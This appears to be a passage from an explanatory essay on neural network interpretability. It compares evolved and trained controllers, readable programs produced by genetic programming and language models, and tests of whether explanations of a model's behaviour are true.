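An ordinary evolutionary algorithm does not reward readability either. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without visitors to guide the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. According to Earle and colleagues, this kind of search fails even when Picbreeder is known to have produced the target picture.

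Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured and entangled networks too, especially when they pursue a single fixed objective. The 2011 result supports this only indirectly, since a larger network is not necessarily more disorderly. Some of the extra size could be dead code, which a technician could remove without untangling anything.

Engineers usually evolve robot controllers for a fixed score. Randall Beer evolved his circle-catching agent this way, and it had no separate part for recognising shapes. The skull network is therefore a poor guide to what a technician will find in an evolved robot.

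### Adding a reward for order

If the fixed target causes the disorder, gradient descent might produce more orderly networks when training also rewards something else. Sheppard and colleagues tested this by adding a second network that tries to compress the first one's activity and then rebuild it. The first network is trained to make this total small:

total loss = error on the task + λ × error in the rebuilt activity

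The number λ sets the weight of the second term. In one version, the second network compressed each neuron's 65,536-pixel pattern into a layer of only two units. It could rebuild simple, regular patterns much more easily than irregular ones, so this setup favored regular patterns from the first network.

The second network might instead have learned to cope with the irregular patterns. To discourage this, Sheppard and colleagues trained it only on the parts of the activity that it already rebuilt best.

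They trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly with this method. In the successful examples, the neurons' patterns followed the butterfly's shape and symmetry much better than after ordinary training. The method worked better from some random starting points than from others, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also contained many near-copies of the same regular pattern, so it was tidier than the ordinary network but more redundant than the evolved one.

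Sheppard and colleagues then tried the method on a task where they could measure a practical benefit. A network had to divide numbers modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half.

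Networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. In one ordinary run, the network answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to do as well on new ones. Over eight runs with a standard penalty on large weights, the median for new problems was 98,000 steps. Adding the best version of the new method reduced the median to 8,000.

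Each step of the new method takes more computing power, so the saving in time may be smaller. Part of the benefit came just from forcing the activity through a narrow layer. In one version, a second network with fixed random weights still made learning about three times faster.

The division experiment measures how soon a network learns a general method, not how well a person can read the network. Sheppard and colleagues warn that a network that is hard to interpret may still be well organised, in a way people do not recognise. Researchers cannot yet reliably distinguish such a network from a jumble of special cases, so a technician who fails to understand a controller cannot conclude that it is disorderly.

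### Repairing one part without damaging another

A network's organisation also matters when somebody has to correct it. If a technician retrains the hospital robot to ignore reflections on shiny floors, the robot may get worse at detecting trolleys. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

Lehman and Stanley tested this with the Picbreeder pictures. In one task, they took an evolved network and one trained by gradient descent, and retrained each on only the part of the picture around the skull's mouth, gradually opening the mouth and then closing it. They repeated this 30 times and checked the rest of the face after each cycle. The evolved network kept the face largely intact, while the other gradually corrupted it.

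The evolved network had this advantage only when the change suited its structure. When the researchers retrained it to draw an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, it too forgot a great deal. It also forgot more when they added spare neurons, which retraining could use to bypass the orderly structure.

The choice of task may have favored the evolved network, because Lehman and Stanley had created the open mouth by changing one of that network's weights. They used an image-editing model to make two new targets, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. At first the evolved network did worse on a pixel-by-pixel measure, mainly because the eye sockets in its image grew, but after enough cycles it again forgot less. Not every new target they tried worked equally well.

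They also improved a network trained by gradient descent. During the initial training on the butterfly, they penalised neurons that responded differently to matching points on the left and right. This reduced later forgetting by 47% on average over 20 runs. Penalising differences between the top and bottom made forgetting worse, because the butterfly does not have that symmetry. An engineer using this method has to know which regularity to ask for, which is much less obvious for a hospital corridor than for a butterfly.

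### Evolution compared with gradient descent

These results are easier to reconcile when grouped by both the search method and what the search rewarded. The table includes an earlier experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson, who evolved networks with and without a penalty for connections.

| Search method | Fixed target or score only | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Larger networks than Picbreeder's originals; tangled networks when connections cost nothing | Orderly networks from Picbreeder; more separate groups of units when connections had a cost |
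| Gradient descent | Disorderly skull, butterfly and apple networks | More orderly butterfly networks in some runs |

Evolution and training both produced disordered networks when they optimized only for a target or score, and both could produce more orderly ones under other pressures. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that either kind of network is inherently more opaque. Readability seems to depend more on what the search rewards than on whether the search is called evolution.

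The evidence is weakest for evolution towards a fixed picture, because the 2011 result concerns the size of the networks rather than how orderly they are. Researchers could test the claim more directly by evolving several networks towards the skull, without visitors, and displaying every neuron as Kumar and colleagues did. If those networks were as orderly as Picbreeder's, evolution itself would explain more of the order.

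How far the results apply to large models is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but every time it was asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9. They take this as a sign that it had separate methods for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. It may have learned a single method for addition, or enough separate ones to cover these cases. Nobody can tell which from its correct answers, just as nobody could tell the two skull networks apart by looking at their pictures.

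## Asking the search for a program people can read

An engineer who has not yet built the hospital robot's controller can limit the search to controllers that people can read. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's preference for decision trees is consistent with this approach. The engineer still has to choose what kind of program to search for, and may lose some performance by ruling out other kinds.

### A penalty for length

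Genetic programming produces programs instead of tables of weights, but the programs tend to fill with dead code. A common remedy, *parsimony pressure*, subtracts a charge for length from the fitness:

adjusted fitness = score − c × length

The length counts every operation, number and sensor reading in the program. The engineer chooses c. Suppose the search has found both "speed = d" and its padded version, where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle and *b* is the battery charge. It has also found a longer program that slows down near doorways and scores three points more.

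| Program | Length | Score | Adjusted, c = 0.25 | Adjusted, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 90 | 89.75 | 89.5 |
| d + 0 × (3 × b − d) | 9 | 90 | 87.75 | 85.5 |
| Slows near doorways | 9 | 93 | 90.75 | 88.5 |

The search ranks the short program above its padded version at both values of c. It chooses the program that slows near doorways over "speed = d" when c is 0.25, but chooses "speed = d" when c is 0.5, even though the robot would drive better with the longer program.

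*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) discusses this trade-off for programs that schedule factory work. It warns that strict size limits can make the population less varied and remove pieces that later programs could have used. An engineer can also limit the depth of the tree or allow only certain combinations of operations, but then has to know in advance roughly what a good program looks like.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

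Another approach is to train a neural network first and then fit a readable program to its behaviour. A well-known example is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It copies a trained network into a decision tree:

1. The network controls the system, and VIPER records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records.
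3. The tree takes control, and VIPER records the situations it gets into.
4. VIPER looks up what the network would have done in those situations, adds the answers to the records and fits a new tree.
5. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

Steps 3 and 4 matter because a tree makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the network never encountered. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly:

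weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action

The network supplies both values. For a hospital robot, the weight would be small in an empty corridor and large at the top of a staircase.

Using a simplified version of the video game Pong, the researchers showed that software can check a tree for failures. The software found a starting position from which the tree's paddle would miss the ball. The tree for the full game had hundreds of nodes, and it received measurements such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, so it did not have to learn to extract them from the raw image.

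If the tree replaces the network, a trace through the tree faithfully explains what the robot did. If the hospital keeps the network in control and uses the tree only to explain it, the explanation may be wrong whenever the two disagree. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* that such copies of a network also tend to work poorly outside the conditions the network was trained for. The engineer also has to train the network before copying it.

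### A language model that edits the program

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which language models make the changes that random mutation makes in genetic programming. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs, a language model that varies them and an evaluator that supplies the fitness. The process works like this:

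1. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and scores it.
2. The system selects one or more of the better programs from its database.
3. It puts their code into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes.
4. It runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program works and ranks highly enough, the system adds it to the database.
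6. The system returns to step 2.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve's database keeps the highest scorers but also preserves variety, using measures such as a program's length and complexity. A good short program can therefore survive alongside a slightly better long one, even if the score doesn't penalize length.

A language model has learned from code that people wrote, so unlike random mutation, it tends to use descriptive names, familiar methods and comments. But the evaluator scores only what the program does, unless the user adds a score for simplicity.

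Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users working on mathematical problems spent many months adjusting their goals, because they discovered hidden constraints only after seeing early results. An engineer who wants a robot to behave well around patients would probably find it no easier to write down everything that matters.

### A readable rule for Google's data centres

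Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has unused processors, or the reverse. Engineers call the unused part "stranded resources", and AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs is meant to reduce it, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*.

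The rule is short enough to work through by hand. Let p be the share of a machine's free processors that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine a score, and a higher score is better:

score = −(p + m + p/m + m/p)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | p | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
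| B | 4 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The rule prefers machine A, where the job would use equal shares of both resources. On machine B, the job would leave 28 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it. The two ratios in the formula add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so a reader can see how the rule avoids stranding resources. A reader cannot tell from the formula why all four terms should count equally.

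Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Its researchers preferred the rule to a policy learned by deep reinforcement learning, partly because readable code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

Google has also put a trained model into the same scheduler to predict how long virtual machines will run. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* explains that engineers compiled the model directly into Borg so that they could test and release it like any other code change. It typically makes a prediction in 9 millionths of a second. So ease of deployment is a weaker reason to prefer readable code than it may seem, although compiling a model doesn't make it easier to interpret.

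### Readable controllers compared with neural networks

Hu and colleagues tested the same general approach on controllers. Their system, MLES, evolves Python programs with a language model that can also interpret images. After each trial, it shows the language model the controller's code and a picture of what the controller did. The model can then try to correct a particular failure, such as leaving the track at a bend.

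The experiments used two standard simulations. In Lunar Lander, the controller receives eight measurements, such as height and tilt, and chooses which engine to fire. In Car Racing, it receives an image of the track from above and sets the steering, throttle and brake. A score above 1 in Lunar Lander means every landing was safe, and a score of 100 in Car Racing means the car completed every track. DQN and PPO are common reinforcement learning methods for training neural networks.

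| Controller | Lander, training | Lander, new landings | Racing, training | Racing, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Network trained with DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| Network trained with PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Program evolved without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Program evolved with pictures (MLES) | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

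The figures are averages over five runs. The MLES programs performed about as well as the PPO networks, one of which had 4.5 million parameters. Evolving a racing program cost about 42 US cents in language model fees.

The comparison has limits. The networks started from random weights, whereas the programs started from a simple controller that already partly worked. Without that controller, the same language model reached only 0.667 on Lunar Lander, although a newer model reached 1.013. Hu and colleagues also gave every method the same number of trials, and a network might have improved with more.

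The pictures revealed a fault that the score didn't reflect. One program evolved without the pictures completed a whole track, but left the road at the last bend and swerved back. It still received the full score, so a system that used only scores had no basis for correcting it.

Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a background in computer science to review the programs for readability. The students reported that they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a test of whether the students could predict what the lander would do next.

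### Unexplained numbers and misleading comments

Hu and colleagues published their best programs, so anyone can try to read them. The lander's program is only about 20 lines long without its introductory notes. It sets a target height using this formula:

target height = 0.3 × sideways distance + 0.7 × (vertical speed)²

The names make the purpose fairly clear, but nothing explains the numbers 0.3 and 0.7. The search kept them because the program scored well on five training landings. An engineer who wanted to land a heavier craft would not know which one to change.

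Some of the comments are wrong or misleading. One branch has a comment about the *right* engine, but the branch selects action 1, which the program's notes list as the *left* engine. A technician who relied on the comment would inspect the wrong engine.

Another comment includes the phrase "increased sensitivity". When the lander is not rotating, the starting program corrects a tilt if 0.5 × the error exceeds 0.05, which means an error above 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), and the evolved program does so if 1.6 × the error exceeds 0.15, which means an error above about 0.094 radians (5.4 degrees). The sensitivity to tilt has therefore hardly changed. The increase may be relative to a version later than the starting program, but a reader who has only the final program cannot tell.

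The racing program contains a variable called `curbs_mask`, which is supposed to mark the red and white kerbs at sharp bends. It selects pixels with a hue of at least 180, but the image library stores hues as numbers from 0 to 179, so the mask is always empty. The car drives well without it, so a trial that measures only driving would never reveal the mistake. A technician who trusted the name would believe the car could detect kerbs.

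A careful reader can catch all these mistakes by checking each comment against the code beside it. This is harder when the program is too complicated to read and a language model explains it in a separate text. Xu and colleagues' system, EvoSpeak, produces such explanations for scheduling rules evolved by genetic programming. The rules are trees that combine factory measurements with abbreviated names, and they can become too large for a person to follow. A language model analyzes the finished tree and writes a report on how the tree makes decisions.

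The report is easier to read than the tree, but the tree makes the scheduling decisions. The language model might overlook a branch or describe a sensible strategy that the tree does not follow, and a manager who cannot read the tree would have no way to notice. Someone needs to check the report against the tree's decisions before the factory relies on it, but a fluent report may make that check seem unnecessary.

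### The simplest program that predicts a player

A readable program can also describe a system whose inner steps remain unreadable. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to compare how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. They had records of 411 people playing 300 rounds against simple computer opponents, and collected similar games from four language models. AlphaEvolve then searched for programs that predicted each player's next move.

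Each program received one score for its predictions and another for its simplicity. The simplicity score was based on *Halstead effort*, an estimate of how hard a program is to understand, which depends on how many operations and quantities it contains and how many of them are different. The researchers did not have to decide in advance how many points a shorter program was worth. They waited until the search had finished and then chose

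the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best.

The program chosen to model people kept a single tally of how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept separate tallies of what the opponent played after rock, after paper and after scissors. Only the second program can use a pattern such as an opponent usually playing rock after paper. This may explain why Gemini won more often than people did.

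Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses and do not claim that people or language models work this way inside. This caution is justified, because a program evolved for another language model predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's play as well as the program evolved for Gemini did. Good predictions therefore cannot show which program is closer to the real process. The rule selects the simplest of the good programs, but even that one may not be simple, and the one for OpenAI's GPT 5.1 is about 130 lines long.

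### Following the search

When a language model proposes the changes, it can write a reason for each one, which should make the record of a search more useful than a list of random mutations. Hu and colleagues trace the ancestors of their best racing program and show what each change was meant to correct. A stated reason can still be wrong, because the evaluator tests only the new code.

A search may also produce too many programs for people to follow. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers to examine a search that had produced 50 programs. One complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". A member of the research team, who had extensive experience with such searches, routinely pasted the code into ChatGPT to find out what idea it used.

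Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro to make the search easier to follow. It gives an overview of all the programs, groups them by strategy and lets the user compare any of them. The user can also suggest a change, combine two programs or stop the search from developing a program further. In a test with 12 participants, people understood the search better and found the work less demanding than with an existing tool.

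EvoMaestro relies on language models for many of its explanations, including the notes on individual lines of code. Users depend on the accuracy of those notes when they decide which programs to develop. But the code is on the same screen, so they can read it before acting, which is an advantage over a finished report.

### What a checkable program costs

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a language model performs when it has to supply a program as well as an answer. The study used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow group light blue.

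The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 93 puzzles when it only had to produce the new grid. When it had to write a program that produced the grid, the best method solved 68. The comparison somewhat favours answering without a program, because the researchers allowed more model calls for it. But 21 of the puzzles the model solved without a program were not solved by any program-writing method they tried. It solved nine others only by writing a program.

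The model usually found a program that reproduced all the examples. It did so for 106 puzzles, but for at least 38 of them the program it submitted failed on the new grid. Each failed program faithfully explained the model's answer, since running it had produced that answer, but it contained the wrong rule. A robot's program could likewise pass every trial in one corridor and fail in another.

Using programs also reduced the number of calls to the model. The researchers could run a program on the examples without calling the model again, and stop once they had two programs that fitted all the examples but gave different answers for the new grid. This left up to 49% of the permitted calls unused. Stopping at the first program that fitted left more unused but solved ten fewer puzzles. They also used an ordinary evolutionary algorithm to improve programs the model had already written, which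 solved between nine and ten more puzzles without more model calls. When the algorithm started without any of the model's programs, it found none that fitted the examples.

These figures come from one model and one kind of puzzle. The programs had to be checkable, which is easier to measure than whether a person can understand them. Requiring programs to be both checkable and understandable could involve a larger tradeoff.

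### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often use black boxes that perform no better than models they could read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she argues that important decisions should come from readable models, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute.

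Part of her argument is that if a simple model explained a black box perfectly, it would always give the same result as the black box, and nobody would need the black box. If the simple model agrees with it 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it may not know which.

Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones. US courts have used a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that is about as accurate. She reasons that when many models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Wang and colleagues similarly found that many programs of very different complexity had nearly the same prediction score in rock-paper-scissors.

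Rudin's argument is strongest when each input is meaningful on its own, such as a person's age or previous offences. The usual reply is that a camera image consists of thousands of brightness values that mean nothing individually, and that nobody knows of a readable model that recognises objects or handles language as well as a large neural network.

The reply still appears to be correct in October 2026, though researchers have found partial exceptions. Rudin's group built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of earlier pictures, and it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. But in 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the parts it treats as similar may not look alike to a person. Hu and colleagues' racing program works directly from images and performed as well as a neural network, but its road is always grey and its grass always green,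 while a hospital corridor has no colours that reliably tell its parts apart.

In the 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They could then trace how a model did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Models with fewer connections were easier to read but less capable. The researchers had not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the billions in some robot controllers.

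Hu and colleagues suggest using a neural network to interpret the images and a readable program to choose the action. The technician could then trace an action back only as far as the network's output, as happened with the shiny floor. Whether the hospital needs the network depends on the robot's job. A laser rangefinder and a short list of rules may be enough to keep the robot from hitting a wall, but it will probably need a trained network to recognise a patient who has fallen.

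## Testing whether an explanation is true

Suppose the hospital robot has stopped again, and a technician says it stopped because its battery was low. The log shows a low battery, so the claim is plausible. Four tests, described from weakest to strongest, can help show whether it is true.

### Four tests of one claim

The weakest test is *prediction*. If the claim is right, the robot should also stop in other corridors when its battery is low and keep going when it is charged. The technician watches the robot for a week in corridors it has not used before. The claim passes the test because the robot stops 12 times, always with its battery below 20%.

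*Intervention* is a harder test to pass. At the end of a shift, the technician replaces the nearly flat battery with a charged one and immediately sends the robot down the corridor. The robot still stops. The next morning, the technician puts the nearly flat battery back, and the robot drives without stopping. The claim that the controller stops the robot because the battery is low is therefore false. The controller was stopping the robot because its motors were too hot. Hours of driving heat the motors and drain the battery, so the battery level predicted the stops without causing them.

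*Isolation* means leaving out everything the explanation doesn't mention and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. The technician makes a copy of the controller in which only the battery reading can vary, and fixes the other readings at harmless values, such as a clear corridor and cool motors. The technician then compares the copy with the full controller:

error = decisions on which the two differ ÷ all decisions

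The copy never stops, so it gets all 12 stops wrong. If the log contains 1,200 decisions, that is still an error of only 1%, so the technician should check the stops separately. This test can also reveal that a correct explanation is incomplete. Cooling the motors might always keep the robot going, but if the controller stops the robot only when its motors are hot and its load is heavy, an explanation that mentions only heat would fail the test.

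The fourth test checks the technician's method on a *known system*. A colleague writes two controllers, one that stops the robot because of its battery and one that stops it because of heat, and the technician investigates both without knowing which is which. A technician who only looked for readings that coincided with the stops could blame the battery in both cases. Their explanation of the hospital robot would then deserve little trust.

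### Neuroscience applied to a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a known system, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Other researchers had already photographed the chip's circuits and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, were connected. A simulation based on this wiring calculated the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

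Jonas and Kording ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each on a simulated chip. The simulation was too slow for anybody to play, so they studied the chip as it started each game.

Many computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, for example to add two numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. An arithmetic unit adds the numbers, which are held in small stores called registers, and the chip moves on to the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead to a description like this.

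| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | These do simple jobs such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors "tuned" to brightness | The five published examples have no direct connection with brightness |
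| Comparing transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs but strong overall coordination, as in brains | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain signals | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are correct, but the method missed others |
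| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but say little about how the chip processes information |

The experiment with disabled transistors shows how a sound result can lead to a false explanation. The researchers forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 transistors each stopped two games and 186 each stopped only one. If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, then Donkey Kong cannot start without it, but it would be wrong to conclude that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor" whose purpose is to run that game. An isolation test would expose the mistake, because the transistors that only Donkey Kong needs could not run the game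 without the 1,560 that every game needs.

The chip is built entirely from logic, and the simulation gave the researchers complete, noise-free data. They still found it opaque because they were examining it at the wrong level. A corridor robot with four rules would be just as puzzling to a technician who recorded the transistors in its computer instead of reading its rules. Pocket's *how brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* connects the study with the neuroscientist David Marr's comparison of explaining perception by neurons alone to explaining a bird's flight by its feathers alone.

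Jonas and Kording thought they could have learned more by making the chip repeat one operation while they disabled its parts. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

### Replies to the chip study

Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the study was controversial. One objection is that brains are not computer chips. Jonas and Kording accept this and advise caution about generalising from chips to brains. They also point out that the chip should have been easier to study, because it is much smaller, has one type of component and always behaves the same way in the same conditions. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) mentions the objection but defends the principle of checking methods on a known system. The objection matters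 less for robots, whose controllers usually run on computer chips.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that a description of a neural circuit should preserve how the circuit computes its result as well as which output it gives for each input. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (2024) considers whether the techniques engineers use to understand electronic systems could help explain brains.

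According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and more data would not have supplied one. The paper predicts that the gap between wiring and explanation will be far greater in large language models. An engineer can find the right level of description for a chip by looking up its design, but a trained network has no such design. An investigator therefore has to propose a theory and test it, and more than one theory may pass.

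### One behaviour with many explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, which can be adapted to the robot. Two units, A and B, each copy the obstacle sensor, and the robot stops if either is on:

A = obstacle
B = obstacle
stop = A or B

If the technician removes B, the robot still stops at every obstacle and nowhere else, so "A makes it stop" passes the isolation test. "B makes it stop" also passes. The two explanations are equally simple, so choosing the simpler one doesn't help. Disabling A alone has no effect on the robot, so the technician might conclude that A has nothing to do with stopping.

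If the technician instead switches A on in a clear corridor, the robot stops. An explanation that mentions only B does not fit this result. Switching B on also stops the robot, so only the explanation that includes both units fits all the results.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output. They had trained it to answer yes if exactly one input was on. They searched it in two ways:

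1. They removed different combinations of units and connections and found 85 smaller networks that still gave every correct answer. They then tried to label each remaining unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each smaller network could be labelled in about 536 consistent ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.
2. They took two logical formulas for the task and looked for units that matched the steps in each. To test a match, they recorded some units' activity on one input, copied it into a run on another input and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

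These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. In another network they describe in detail, two of the matching formulas use the same units and differ only in whether a unit stands for "both inputs are on" or its opposite. Other matches place the same step in different units, which would matter to a technician deciding which unit to change.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the two middle layers from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They did not test large language models, but they think anyone who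 expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why it would.

Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. If two explanations correctly predict whether the robot will stop in the next corridor, the hospital can use either. Méloux and colleagues also describe a related dispute, in which Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention could produce a misleading explanation by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found by their method was still useful for predicting and controlling the network. Both points can be true, but a technician who has to repair the robot needs to know which pathway it normally uses.

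### Plausible explanations of random networks

Some methods produce a plausible explanation even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions of the salmon's brain that some matched by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

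Similar false discoveries occur with neural networks that have random weights. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to random language models and found features that appeared meaningful. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. The investigator then calculates how often such copies would do as well as the trained network by chance:

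p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

If none of 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, p can be as low as 0.0099.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model. They trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads information from a network's activity, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Random layers still pass on information about the words in a review, so a successful probe does not show that training taught BERT to recognise opinions.

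Some findings pass this check. In another language model, probes estimated the locations of named places better from the final layers than from copies in which those layers were random. The model's representation of the words already contained some of that information, and training added more.

A technician could run the same check by feeding the robot's recorded camera images to a copy of its network with random weights. If the method still identifies a shiny floor as the cause, its explanation doesn't depend on anything the network learned. Passing the check would make the explanation more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because several incompatible explanations might all pass.

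The two papers come from the same French research unit, so they are not fully independent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework by arguing that many of the improvements so far have been statistical checks. It also argues that researchers who believe each network carries out one true algorithm may be right, but would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

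### The cost of a correct answer

Even when a question has a definite answer, a computer may need an impractical amount of time to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by the time needed to answer questions about them. One question concerns the *sufficient reason* for a decision, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any fact from it would break the guarantee.

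Suppose a robot stops if somebody presses its stop button, or if its battery is low and it is far from its charger. In one incident, all three conditions were true. A technician can test a possible reason for the stop by fixing the conditions it contains and trying every combination of the others.

| Facts held fixed | Combinations in which the robot stops | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
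| Battery low | 3 of 4 | No | – |
| Battery low, far from charger | 2 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Button pressed | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Button pressed, battery low | 2 of 2 | Yes | No |

A low battery is not a sufficient reason for the robot to have stopped, because it would have kept going with a low battery if it had been near its charger and nobody had pressed the button. There are two minimal reasons for the stop, and the smaller is that somebody pressed the button.

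With three facts, the technician can do this by hand for any kind of controller. Barceló and colleagues studied how the work grows with the size of the model, for models that turn yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. They compared three types:

- A *decision diagram* is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin.
- A *linear model* adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.
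- The neural networks have one or more layers of units between the inputs and the output.

In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. "Hard" means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest facts that must change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
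| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| With some facts fixed, how many combinations of the others give "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Harder still" means the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could instantly solve the problem marked "hard" for decision diagrams in the same row.

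Neural networks are never easier to analyze than decision diagrams or linear models, which supports the usual view that they are harder to interpret. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree, which is a simple kind of decision diagram. That question is easy for linear models, but counting combinations is hard for them, although a computer can quickly find a good approximation of the count.

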